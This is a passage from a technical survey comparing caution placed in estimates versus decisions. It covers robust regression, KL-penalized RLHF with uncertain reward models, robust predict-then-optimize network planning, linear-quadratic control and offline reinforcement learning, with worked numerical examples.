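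If the analyst instead limits the combined size of the column errors in some norm, the penalty is the dual norm of the coefficients, much like the dual-norm penalty on decisions. The result also gives the penalty a physical meaning, since $c_i$ is the size of the measurement error in feature $i$ that the fit can withstand.

Wasserstein balls lead to similar formulas. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, consider balls of radius $\delta$ in which the features can move but the outcomes cannot. Let $e_i$ be the residual of case $i$ and $\|\theta\|_*$ the dual norm of the coefficients. If the root-mean-square movement is at most $\delta$, the worst-case mean squared error is

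$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i e_i^2}+\delta\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2,$$

and minimizing it gives a variant of Lasso. If instead each case can move by at most $\delta$, the worst case is the average of $(|e_i|+\delta\|\theta\|_*)^2$, which is the objective of adversarial training. With residuals of 1 and 7 and $\delta\|\theta\|_*=1$, the two worst cases are 36 and 34. The first is larger because it allows more movement in the case that already fits badly. Stefansson and colleagues also show that, for the whole family between these two, a suitable $\delta$ doesn't depend on how noisy the outcomes are.

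The equality requires the right match between the measure of fit and the set of errors. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, give an example where it fails. Suppose the analyst still minimizes the length of the residual but now lets every entry of the data matrix be off by up to $\lambda$. The worst case then lies somewhere between

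$$\|b-A\theta\|_2+\lambda\|\theta\|_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \|b-A\theta\|_2+\sqrt m\,\lambda\|\theta\|_1,$$

where $m$ is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, the two penalties differ by a factor of 100. No penalty on the coefficients alone matches the worst case exactly, because the damage also depends on how the residuals are spread over the cases. If the analyst measures fit by the sum of absolute residuals instead, the equality returns. Where it fails, Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the penalized and worst-case problems may have no solution in common, whatever the strength of the penalty.

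Even where the equality holds, it concerns only the choice of coefficients. Choosing them this way protects the fit against errors in the recorded features. It doesn't necessarily protect a later decision against overestimated options, and ridge regression failed to do so in the refugee example.

### Rescaling the reward or changing the reference

In RLHF, the estimate and the decision meet in the formula for the best KL-penalized policy:

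$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose developers multiply the learned reward by a positive number $w$. The objective becomes

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; w\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\tfrac{\beta}{w}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

so the best policy is the same as if they had divided $\beta$ by $w$. Halving every reward is equivalent to doubling $\beta$.

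Shrinking all the rewards for a prompt towards their average by the same factor has this effect too, because the average only adds a constant. Shrinking a reward model uniformly is therefore equivalent to increasing the KL penalty. An analyst picking the single highest estimate was unaffected by uniform shrinkage, since it left the ranking unchanged. But a policy is optimized for reward minus a KL penalty, and shrinkage makes differences in reward smaller relative to that penalty.

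Developers may instead want to distrust some responses more than others. Suppose they subtract an uncertainty penalty $u(y)$ from the learned reward. Define a new reference policy

$$\pi_u(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-u(y)/\beta}}{C},\qquad C=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-u(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $\pi_u$ into the definition of KL gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r-u]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_u)+\beta\log C.$$

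The last term doesn't depend on the policy. A pessimistic reward model with the original reference therefore leads to the same policy as the unadjusted reward model with a reference that already gives the doubtful responses less probability.

Developers could choose $u = \hat r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to obtain any policy $\pi$ that gives every response some probability, whether they put the caution in the reward or in the reference. The policy they get depends on what they know about the reward model's errors when they set $u$.

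*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) uses both penalties with separate coefficients, $\beta_1$ for KL and $\beta_2$ for uncertainty. The uncertainty penalty multiplies a response's odds by $e^{-\beta_2u/\beta_1}$, by the formula above, so its effect depends on both coefficients. With $\beta_2u=4$, the factor is 0.018 at $\beta_1=1$ but 0.135 at $\beta_1=2$. Developers who raise $\beta_1$ for safety therefore weaken the effect of the uncertainty penalty, unless they also raise $\beta_2$.

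A worst-case calculation can supply the penalty $u$. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution $p$ of plausible rewards for each response. They imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$ at a cost of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$. The resulting worst-case reward is

$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

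which equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ if $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The worst case over distributions thus amounts to lowering each estimate by an amount that grows with its variance. Hahami and colleagues use one $\beta$ for both the policy and the adversary but point out that the two need not be equal. They also derive a formula with the opposite sign, $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, from a Bayesian reading of the same objective. That version favors uncertain responses, so the KL-penalized objective does not by itself imply pessimism about the reward.

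### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reward model badly overrates the rare one.

| Response | Reference probability | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 5 | −1 |

The next table compares the reference policy with the best policies under three settings. Learned value is the average learned reward before any deduction.

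| Policy | A | B | C | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.151 | 0.402 | 0.448 | 2.64 | −0.05 |
| $\beta=2$ | 0.350 | 0.565 | 0.085 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| $\beta=1$, with 4 deducted from C | 0.269 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

At $\beta=1$, the odds of C against A rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. In this small example of overoptimization, the learned value is nearly five times that of the reference policy, while the true value falls below zero.

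Doubling $\beta$ cuts the factor for C to about 12, but it also cuts the factor for B from 2.7 to 1.6, although B's reward was correct. The gain from B and the loss from C nearly cancel, and the true value returns to that of the reference policy. Halving all the learned rewards at $\beta=1$ would give the same policy. No other $\beta$ does much better, since the highest true value is about 0.51, near $\beta=3.5$.

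Deducting 4 from C's reward raises the true value to 0.70, close to the 0.72 that training on the true rewards would give at $\beta=1$. C's reward is then still 2 points too high, at 1, but this error does little harm because C starts out so rare. Developers could get the same policy by leaving the reward at 5 and lowering C's reference probability from 0.01 to about 0.0002.

All of this depends on the uncertainty estimate picking out C. If it assigns no penalty to C, or the same penalty to all three responses, the policy at $\beta=1$ is unchanged and the true value is −0.05 again. If it takes 4 from B instead, the true value drops to −0.73. A higher $\beta$ gives up some of the benefit when the estimate is right and prevents most of the damage when it misses C:

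| | 4 deducted from C | Nothing deducted |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| $\beta=2$ | 0.60 | 0.48 |

With these numbers, $\beta=2$ has the higher average once the chance of missing C exceeds about 17%. Developers may have little idea of that chance. Hahami and colleagues note that a reward model trained in the usual way provides no measure of its own uncertainty. Developers can't judge the risk from the learned value either, because it is highest for the worst policy in the example.

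### The adversary behind the KL penalty

The KL penalty can itself be written as a worst case over rewards. Let $D(y)$ be a possible reduction in the reward of response $y$, where a negative value means an increase. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r-D] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{D(y)/\beta}\le 1.$$

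The proof needs one application of Jensen's inequality. For any allowed $D$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[D]}{\beta}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) =\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{D/\beta}}{\pi}\right] \le \log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{D(y)/\beta}\le 0,$$

so the average reduction is at most $\beta$ times KL. The choice $D=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ reaches this limit and is allowed, because the sum in the constraint is then the sum of the probabilities in $\pi$, which is 1.

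Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a version for a wide range of policy penalties. In their version, the adversary can choose any reward but is penalized for departing from the given one. With an entropy penalty on the policy, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned the adversary's penalty into the constraint above.

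Under the constraint, the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others, and lowering a reward uses less of the budget when the response is rare under the reference policy. The reward for a response with reference probability $p$ can fall by at most $\beta\log(1/p)$, which is $4.6\beta$ for response C and $13.8\beta$ for a one-in-a-million response. The KL penalty therefore allows for larger reward-model errors on rarer responses, but this allowance grows slowly, and heavy-tailed errors can exceed it. The set also does not account for how many human comparisons support each score, except insofar as the reference policy reflects this.

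In the example at $\beta=1$, the adversary's reductions against the optimal policy are −1.20 for A, −0.20 for B and 3.80 for C, which leave all three responses with a reward of 1.20. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition, and it holds for the optimal policy whenever the penalty is KL. Husain and colleagues had shown that the regularized policy is optimal for the adversary's reward without a penalty, but when every response has the same reward, so is every other policy. Developers therefore could not put the worst-case reward into a reward model, drop the KL penalty and expect to recover the regularized policy. The reductions produce that policy only if they can change in response to the policy during optimization.

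The worst-case form also guarantees that the true value is at least the penalized objective if the reward model's actual errors satisfy the constraint. In the example, the penalized objective is 1.20 and the true value is −0.05, so the errors must violate the constraint. The errors are 0, 0 and 6, and the average of $e^D$ under the reference policy is about 5.0. No choice of $\beta$ would satisfy the constraint, because the average of $e^{D/\beta}$ is always above 1 when the errors are never negative and sometimes positive.

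A weaker guarantee covers every error. Subtracting the same constant from all the values of $D$ brings them within the constraint, and the price is that constant:

$$\text{true value}\;\ge\;\text{penalized objective}-\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{D(y)/\beta}.$$

The right-hand side is $1.20-1.61=-0.42$ at $\beta=1$ and $0.71-0.35=0.37$ at $\beta=2$. Raising $\beta$ thus improves the guaranteed value here, although the true value is only as good as the reference policy's.

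The set of reward errors a policy is robust to depends on the objective as well as the policy. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability, gives the same optimal policy as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, because the two objectives differ by a constant. Yet Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary behind the entropy bonus never lowers a reward, so the policy appears to be robust only to increases. Anyone claiming that a policy is robust to certain reward errors therefore needs to state which objective value the guarantee refers to. Brekelmans and colleagues also compare their set with a smaller one from earlier work, which derived the penalty from a chosen set of reward errors rather than the reverse.

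### Where the equivalences fail

Rescaling the reward by one number, or subtracting a fixed $u$, changes the objective in the way described above for every policy, so the equivalence still holds when developers can choose only from a restricted class of policies. It can fail if they rescale the reward by different amounts for different prompts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) points out that a language model uses the same parameters for many prompts and cannot choose a separate distribution for each.

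Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has a short and a long response that the reference policy gives equal probability. The short responses have a reward of 0, and the long ones have rewards of 1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second, with $\beta=1$. If the developers trust the reward model less on the first prompt, they can halve its rewards or double $\beta$ there. With either change, a fully flexible policy would give the long response a probability of 0.62 for the first prompt and 0.27 for the second. But if the model must use the same probability for both prompts, the two changes give different results. Halving the rewards gives 0.44 because it makes the first prompt count for less in the compromise. Doubling $\beta$ doesn't have that effect, so the probability stays at 0.50.

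The formula with $D$ holds for each policy separately, but the results about the adversary's reward need stronger assumptions. The proof that the best policy is also optimal for one fixed worst-case reward swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which requires a convex set of policies. The policies that a neural network can represent generally do not form a convex set. Brekelmans and colleagues also find that the indifference condition fails for suboptimal policies, so if a model cannot reach the unrestricted optimum, the adversary's reward will usually still be higher for some responses than for others.

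Equivalent objectives can also give different results when training stops early. Halving the reward gives gradients half as large as doubling $\beta$ does, so the two policies differ after the same number of plain gradient steps. Some algorithms break the equivalence altogether. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of sampled responses, so halving all the rewards has no effect, but doubling the coefficient of a separate KL term does.

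Reference resets, too, are equivalent to a lower $\beta$ only when training runs to completion. In a reset, developers replace the reference policy with the current policy partway through training. If they optimize fully both before and after a single reset, the final policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{2\hat r/\beta}$, as if they had halved $\beta$ from the start. If they reset before the first round is complete, the two policies will usually differ. Developers can also build caution into the training process. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients during training, with a KL penalty and with reference resets. Gradient regularization performed significantly better than either when the reward model was weaker.

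The KL term is also inexact in practice. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that developers estimate it from samples and clip it, which introduces an error. Suppose they clip the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at 2. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, the penalty on each sample of response C then stops rising at 2, even if C's probability keeps increasing, whereas the exact penalty would reach 3.8.

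Finally, a reward deduction can be rewritten as a new reference only if the penalty $u(y)$ is fixed in advance, and many robust penalties depend on the policy. For example, Wang and colleagues consider a reward model whose average absolute error over the data is at most $\varepsilon$. The worst-case value of a policy is then its learned value minus $\varepsilon$ times the largest ratio of the policy's probability for a response to that response's share of the data.

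Suppose developers add this penalty to the KL-penalized objective in the three-response example, with $\beta=1$, $\varepsilon=0.04$ and data drawn from the reference policy. The best policy is the one they would get by deducting 4 from C's learned reward and nothing from B's. If C's learned reward were 3 instead of 5, the equivalent deductions would be 2.04 from C and 0.04 from B, even though the data and $\varepsilon$ are the same. Each case has equivalent fixed deductions, but developers can calculate them only after solving for the policy, so they could not have built them into the reward model beforehand.

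## Direct comparisons in network planning, control and offline reinforcement learning

*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* compares the two placements most directly. It gives a planner either a cautious optimizer or a cautious predictor and measures the regret of each. The planner must send goods through a network as cheaply as possible. A linear model predicts the cost of each link, or arc, from a few features, but the features may contain errors when the planner uses them.

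### A robust optimizer and a robust predictor

Let $x$ be the features, $\hat c = Bx$ the predicted costs, and $w$ the vector of flows on the arcs. The cautious optimizer, SPrO, leaves the forecast alone and allows for any error in the cost vector of length at most $\lambda$. By the dual-norm formula, it solves

$$\min_w\; \hat c^\top w + \lambda\|w\|_*.$$

With ordinary Euclidean length, this penalty favors splitting the flow among several routes.

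The cautious predictor, SrPO, instead supposes that the features may be off by up to $\lambda$, and raises each cost to the highest value this allows. If $\beta_j$ contains the coefficients for arc $j$, the adjusted forecast is

$$\hat c_j^R = \beta_j^\top x + \lambda\|\beta_j\|_*.$$

An ordinary optimizer then finds the minimum-cost flow under these costs. Both methods train the coefficients to reduce decision regret, as in decision-focused learning. Their convex training losses, SPrO+ and SrPO+, are named after the SPO+ loss, the baseline with no added robustness.

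The cautious predictor raises every cost to its own worst case, although a single error in the features cannot always raise them all that far at once. Suppose one feature raises the cost of one arc and lowers the cost of another by the same amount. Errors in that feature cancel on a route that uses both arcs, but SrPO still adds a margin for each arc. The exact worst case would add $\lambda\|B^\top w\|_*$ to the route's cost, which depends on how the route combines the arcs. SPrO doesn't use this penalty either, because it would make training non-convex.

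Flows cannot be negative, so SrPO's decision is also the robust decision over a box of possible costs, where each cost can rise independently by up to $\lambda\|\beta_j\|_*$. SrPO can therefore also be described as putting caution in the decision. The comparison is as much between a ball and a box of possible costs as between the estimate and decision stages.

### The condition in the theorem

Theorem 5 of the paper gives a condition under which SPrO has the lower expected loss. Let $\Lambda$ be the vector of the norms $\|\beta_j\|_*$, and let $g(w) = \Lambda^\top w - \|w\|_*$ be the difference between the two penalties at $\lambda = 1$. For true costs $c$, let $S$ be the set of flows that are optimal after SrPO's adjustment and $R$ the set that are optimal with SPrO's penalty. The condition is

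$$\min_{s\in S} g(s) - \max_{r\in R} g(r) \;\ge\; \frac{\|c\|_2+\lambda\|\Lambda\|_2}{\lambda}\,D(R),$$

where $D(R)$ is the largest distance between two flows in $R$. The paper interprets a large left-hand side as a sign that the robust predictor pushes the optimizer towards unstable choices.

However, the left-hand side can never be positive. Since $s$ is optimal under one penalty and $r$ under the other,

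$$c^\top s+\lambda\Lambda^\top s \le c^\top r+\lambda\Lambda^\top r, \qquad c^\top r+\lambda\|r\|_* \le c^\top s+\lambda\|s\|_*.$$

Adding these gives $g(s)\le g(r)$. The right-hand side of the condition is never negative, so both sides must be zero. For nonzero costs, this happens only when the two methods have the same single optimal flow.

The theorem also assumes that the true costs follow a standard normal distribution, and its proof treats them as independent of the forecast, which makes the forecast useless. Any rule that always picks a unique flow then has an expected cost of zero. The two losses also use different benchmarks. SrPO's loss compares its flow with the cheapest one, while SPrO's loss compares its flow with the one a robust planner would choose knowing the true costs, which may be more expensive. A lower SPrO loss therefore need not mean a lower cost, and the paper calls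 a lower loss necessary but not sufficient for better performance. The theorem gives almost no reason to prefer either method, so the experiment is the main evidence.

### The network-flow experiment

The base network had 10 nodes, 30 arcs and 10 units of goods to move. Each method learned from 100 clean synthetic samples with five features. The budget $\lambda$ was 10% of the length of the largest predicted cost vector. After training, the researchers corrupted the features in 100 different ways and measured average regret on each corrupted dataset, this time using the minimum-cost flow as the baseline for every method.

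| Run | Robust optimizer (SPrO+) | No added robustness (SPO+) | Robust predictor (SrPO+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | Average 10.3, range 5 to 17 | Average 32.5, range 18 to 45 | Mostly 38 to 85, peaks above 100 |
| Doubled budget | Below SPO+ on all 100 datasets | Average 32.4 | Median 33.1, range 20 to 56 |
| 20 nodes, 60 arcs | Average 7.8, range 5.5 to 11 | Average 28.6 | Range 11 to 43, average below SPO+ |

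The robust optimizer did best in every run, though doubling the budget narrowed its lead. In the base run, its regret also varied less between datasets, with a standard deviation of 2.9 against 6.7 for SPO+. Compared with the baseline, the robust predictor did much worse on the base network, about as well with the doubled budget, and better on the larger network, so these runs don't support a general claim that caution in the predictor is harmful.

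*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* attributes the robust optimizer's advantage to smoother decisions. Suppose two routes have predicted costs of 20 and 21 per unit, and $\lambda = 5$. The robust optimizer sends 57% of the goods by the route that looks cheaper, and if a small error swaps the two predictions, that route's share falls to 43%. The plug-in optimizer sends all the goods by the route that looks cheaper, so the same error moves all of them to the other route.

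But smoothness alone doesn't lower average regret. Splitting the flow raises the cost by 0.43 per unit if the forecast has the right order and lowers it by 0.43 if the order is wrong. With linear costs, plug-in optimization has the lowest expected cost whenever the forecast equals the true average cost given the features, so a robust decision can lower the expected cost only if the forecast is wrong.

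In this experiment the forecasts were very wrong. The researchers added an error of between −1 and 5 times each feature's value, so the corrupted features averaged three times their original size. These errors change the predicted costs by far more than the budget allows, although the paper says that the corrupted data stay within it. The paper also describes drawing each sample's costs around the average features rather than that sample's own features. If so, the features contained no information about the costs, and the corruption would not have affected a model that ignored them.

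The comparison with the robust predictor has two further problems. First, SPO+ and SPrO+ included a small penalty on the coefficients, which the paper says can significantly improve results on new data, but SrPO+ did not. Second, the budget $\lambda$ limits errors in costs for the robust optimizer but errors in features for the robust predictor. Judging from the distributions in the paper, $\lambda$ was roughly 20 in the base run. A cost error vector of that length, spread evenly over 30 arcs, is less than 4 per arc. With coefficients near their true values, the robust predictor would add about 25 to a typical cost of 32, so it was probably far more cautious than the robust optimizer.

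It is also unclear whether SPrO+ was cautious only in training or also in testing. The regret formula applies the ordinary optimizer to each method's coefficients. If that formula is taken literally, SPrO+ used the robust optimizer only in training, and its advantage came from a better estimate. If the planner also used the robust optimizer on the test data, caution in the decision may have contributed.

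### Training for a robust decision

A planner who intends to use a robust optimizer must still decide how to train the predictor. Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, compared adding robustness after training with including it in training. Their robust decision solves

$$z_\gamma(\hat y) = \arg\min_z\; \hat y^\top z+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|z\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted cost vector. As $\gamma$ varies, this gives the same family of decisions as a worst case over Euclidean balls of different sizes.

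They tested four methods on synthetic transportation and portfolio problems, with 20 repetitions of each setting:

- least squares with an ordinary optimizer;
- SPO+ with an ordinary optimizer;
- SPO+ with a robust optimizer added after training;
- RSPO+, which trains the predictor through the robust optimizer that will make the decisions.

RSPO+ had the lowest or nearly the lowest median regret throughout. In the transportation problem, all the methods except least squares did about equally well when the true relationship was linear or when the network had only 50 arcs. RSPO+ began to outperform the others as the relationship became more nonlinear and the network grew. Its cost forecasts were less accurate than those of the two SPO+ methods, even where its decisions were better.

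Both robust methods used a $\gamma$ selected on validation data, so the advantage of RSPO+ is unlikely to come from a better-tuned penalty. SPO+ training mainly has to rank decisions correctly. How widely a robust optimizer spreads its choices also depends on the sizes of the gaps between costs, and adjusting $\gamma$ afterward can only rescale all the gaps together.

In the formula for $z_\gamma$, the decision depends only on $\hat y/\gamma$, so doubling $\gamma$ has the same effect as halving every predicted cost. A linear predictor can cancel the extra caution by doubling its coefficients. If training minimized realized costs exactly and put no limit on the coefficients, every positive $\gamma$ would lead to equally good decisions. With a limit, doubling $\gamma$ permits the same decisions as halving the limit.

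In practice, RSPO+ is a convex substitute for realized cost and does not rescale as freely. With unlimited data and under suitable conditions, the predictor that minimizes it forecasts twice the average cost. Suppose the planner must split one unit of flow between routes with average costs of 20 and 21. The robust optimizer then receives forecasts of 40 and 42, and uses only the lower-cost route as long as $\gamma$ is at most 2. At $\gamma = 4$ it sends a quarter of the flow by the other route, which adds 0.25 to the average cost per unit of flow, however much data the planner collects. Tan and colleagues prove that such a threshold for $\gamma$ exists in general and show how to compute it.

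### Calibrating the uncertainty after prediction

Another approach leaves the predictor untouched and measures its errors on data held out from training. Sun, Liu and Li (2023), in *Predict-then-Calibrate*, divide the held-out data in two. With the first part, they fit a second model $\hat h$ that predicts the size of the forecast error for each cost. With the second part, they find the smallest multiplier $\eta$ for which the box

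$$\hat f(z)\pm\eta\,\hat h(z)$$

contains the whole observed cost vector in a chosen share $\alpha$ of cases. Here $z$ denotes the features and $\hat f$ the original predictor. A robust optimizer then uses the box as its set of possible costs. A second version replaces the box with an ellipsoid, which takes account of correlations between the errors.

The coverage guarantee holds for any predictor. A new cost vector falls inside the set with probability between $\alpha$ and $\alpha+1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of cases in the second part. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, coverage is between 90% and 91%. The worst-case cost is therefore a reliable budget figure on average over contexts, but the guarantee doesn't limit regret, because a poor predictor gets a larger set.

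This margin comes from the errors the model actually made, so unlike a standard error, it reflects misspecification. But calibration, like decision-focused learning, needs the full cost vector for each past case, which the refugee agency lacks. This method's decisions are also nonnegative, so when the uncertainty set is a box, the robust optimizer again chooses the same decision as an ordinary optimizer with every cost raised to its upper limit.

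Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, use the same kind of calibration, known as conformal prediction, and add a second way to set the amount of caution. The decision-maker can name an acceptable cost $\tau$ instead of a coverage level. The optimizer then looks for the decision with the smallest fragility $k$ for which

$$\text{cost}-\tau \le k\times\text{forecast error}$$

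for every possible outcome. Under convexity and duality conditions, when only the objective is uncertain, each target between the extremes corresponds to some size of the uncertainty set. Both settings then lead to the same robust decisions.

In one of their examples, the cost is $x^2/2-dx$, the forecast of $d$ is 1, and the error may be as large as $\theta$, with $\theta$ at most 1. The robust decision is $x=1-\theta$. A planner who lowered the forecast to $1-\theta$ and then optimized as usual would choose the same $x$, so this caution could equally go in the estimate.

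The experiments gave mixed evidence on whether caution helps. In a simulated problem of choosing items within a budget, plug-in optimization achieved an average value of 1,311, and the calibrated robust methods achieved between 1,291 and 1,311 at coverage levels from 60% to 95%. When the forecast was good, caution lowered the average value only slightly, but it didn't raise it. A robust method that ignored the features was so cautious that it chose no items.

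The second experiment used demand data from Dingdong Maicai, a Chinese online grocer. A deep-learning model forecast seven days of demand, and an optimizer scheduled the deliveries. At 90% target coverage, the best robust method cost 7.74% less than plug-in optimization. However, Zhao and colleagues had multiplied each day's actual demand by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.4, which raised demand by 10% on average. If shortages cost more than leftovers, this favors a method that holds extra stock. The plug-in optimizer also used a single forecast, although the best order depends on the whole distribution of demand, as in the newsvendor problem. Some of the gain may therefore come from accounting for uncertainty at all rather than from planning for the worst case.

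### Plug-in and robust control

Control theory offers a clearer comparison because the true cost of an estimation error can be calculated. In linear-quadratic control, a system's state changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+\text{noise},$$

where $u_t$ is the control. The aim is to minimize the long-run average of a quadratic cost in the state and the control. An engineer who doesn't know $A$ and $B$ can estimate them from data and use the controller that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. This is plug-in optimization, which control theorists call certainty equivalence.

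Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, estimated the system, bounded the estimation error, and designed a robust controller that works for every system within the bound. Their guarantee on the excess cost is proportional to the estimation error $\varepsilon$. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, then proved that the excess cost of plug-in control is of order $\varepsilon^2$ once the error is small enough. Since $\varepsilon$ typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ observations, the guarantee shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for the robust controller and like $1/n$ for plug-in control.

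A system with one state variable shows where the square comes from. Let the next state be $a$ times the current state plus the control and noise of variance 1, and let the cost be the squared state plus the squared control. If $a=1$, the lowest possible average cost is 1.62. The plug-in controller does almost as well:

| Estimate of $a$ | Excess cost |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.005 |
| 1.10 | 0.021 |
| 1.20 | 0.084 |

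Doubling the error roughly quadruples the excess cost because the cost is flat at the best controller, as it was near the best decision in Lam's theorem.

Now suppose the estimate is 1.1 and the engineer knows it is within 0.1 of the truth. The controller with the best worst case is optimal for $a=1.2$. If $a$ is 1.0, this controller's excess cost is 0.084, compared with 0.021 for plug-in control. If $a$ is 1.2, its excess cost is zero, compared with 0.032 for plug-in control. When both values are equally likely, plug-in control has the lower average excess cost.

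In this example, the robust controller's excess cost also shrinks with the square of the error. The first-order rate of Dean and colleagues is an upper bound, so it does not prove that robust controllers lose that much. The cost the robust engineer can promise does contain a first-order margin, and that promised cost is 1.95 here, compared with a plug-in forecast of 1.77.

Plug-in control can fail completely when the error is not small. Suppose the objective weights squared control 1,000 times as heavily as squared deviations of the state. If the estimate of $a$ is 0.95, the system appears to be stable without control, so the plug-in controller barely intervenes. If $a$ is really 1.05, the state grows by about 4% per step under that controller and the average cost is infinite. A robust controller designed for errors of up to 0.1 would keep the system stable. Dean and colleagues found in simulations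 that plug-in controllers sometimes failed to stabilize the system. The second-order guarantee of Mania and colleagues requires a more accurate estimate than robust control does, so robust control is most useful when data are scarce and instability is possible.

### Conservative values and behavior constraints in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. Many methods estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and choose actions with high values. Each estimate depends on the estimated values of later actions, so an overestimate at one step can spread to earlier ones, and the optimizer's curse can occur at every step.

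Some methods put the caution in the value estimates, and others constrain the policy. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favors and raises those of actions in the data. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) fits values in the usual way but penalizes the policy for departing from the recorded actions. This method matched more complicated ones on standard benchmarks and cut the running time by more than half.

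With a single state, one form of conservative value estimation is exactly a constraint on the policy. Let $\beta(a)$ be the share of the data with action $a$, $\pi(a)$ its probability under the new policy, and $\hat r(a)$ its estimated reward. Suppose the algorithm chooses $Q$ to minimize

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb E_\pi[Q]-\mathbb E_\beta[Q]\big)+\tfrac12\mathbb E_\beta\big[(Q-\hat r)^2\big].$$

The solution and the resulting value of the policy are

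$$Q(a)=\hat r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right), \qquad \mathbb E_\pi[Q]=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\alpha\left(\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\beta(a)}-1\right).$$

The last bracket is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the data. Lowering the values this way is therefore the same as leaving them unchanged and adding a chi-squared penalty to the policy.

For example, suppose action A makes up 90% of the data with an estimated reward of 1, and action B makes up 10% with an estimated reward of 2. At $\alpha=0.15$, the best policy chooses B 40% of the time, and the conservative values are 1.05 for A and 1.55 for B. If the algorithm kept these values fixed and picked the higher one, it would choose B every time. So the value adjustment must keep changing with the policy, as with the adversary behind the KL penalty.

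When there are several steps, the result also depends on whether the penalty is included in the values of future states. If it is, an action gets a lower value when it leads to a state where the policy must depart from the data. If the penalty applies only when the algorithm updates the policy, the action's value doesn't include that later penalty. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) compared these two versions in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using the same measures of distance from the data, and found that including the penalty in the values worked slightly better.

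*A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) proved that the two approaches can still coincide over many steps. One-step methods estimate $Q^\beta$, the value of taking an action and then following the policy that produced the data. They then improve the policy once while keeping it near the data. Methods with a regularized critic, such as conservative Q-learning, repeatedly update both the values and the policy.

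In the version that Eysenbach and colleagues analyze, a penalty coefficient of 1 multiplies each action's value by $\beta(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$. The new policy's average value in a state is then

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\beta(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,Q(s,a)=\sum_a\beta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a).$$

The new policy cancels out, so the values of future states are those of the old policy, however often the algorithm updates them. The policy maximizes the average logarithm of the adjusted value, which requires positive values. This objective equals

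$$\mathbb E_\pi[\log Q^\beta(s,a)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta),$$

the same as for a one-step method with a KL constraint.

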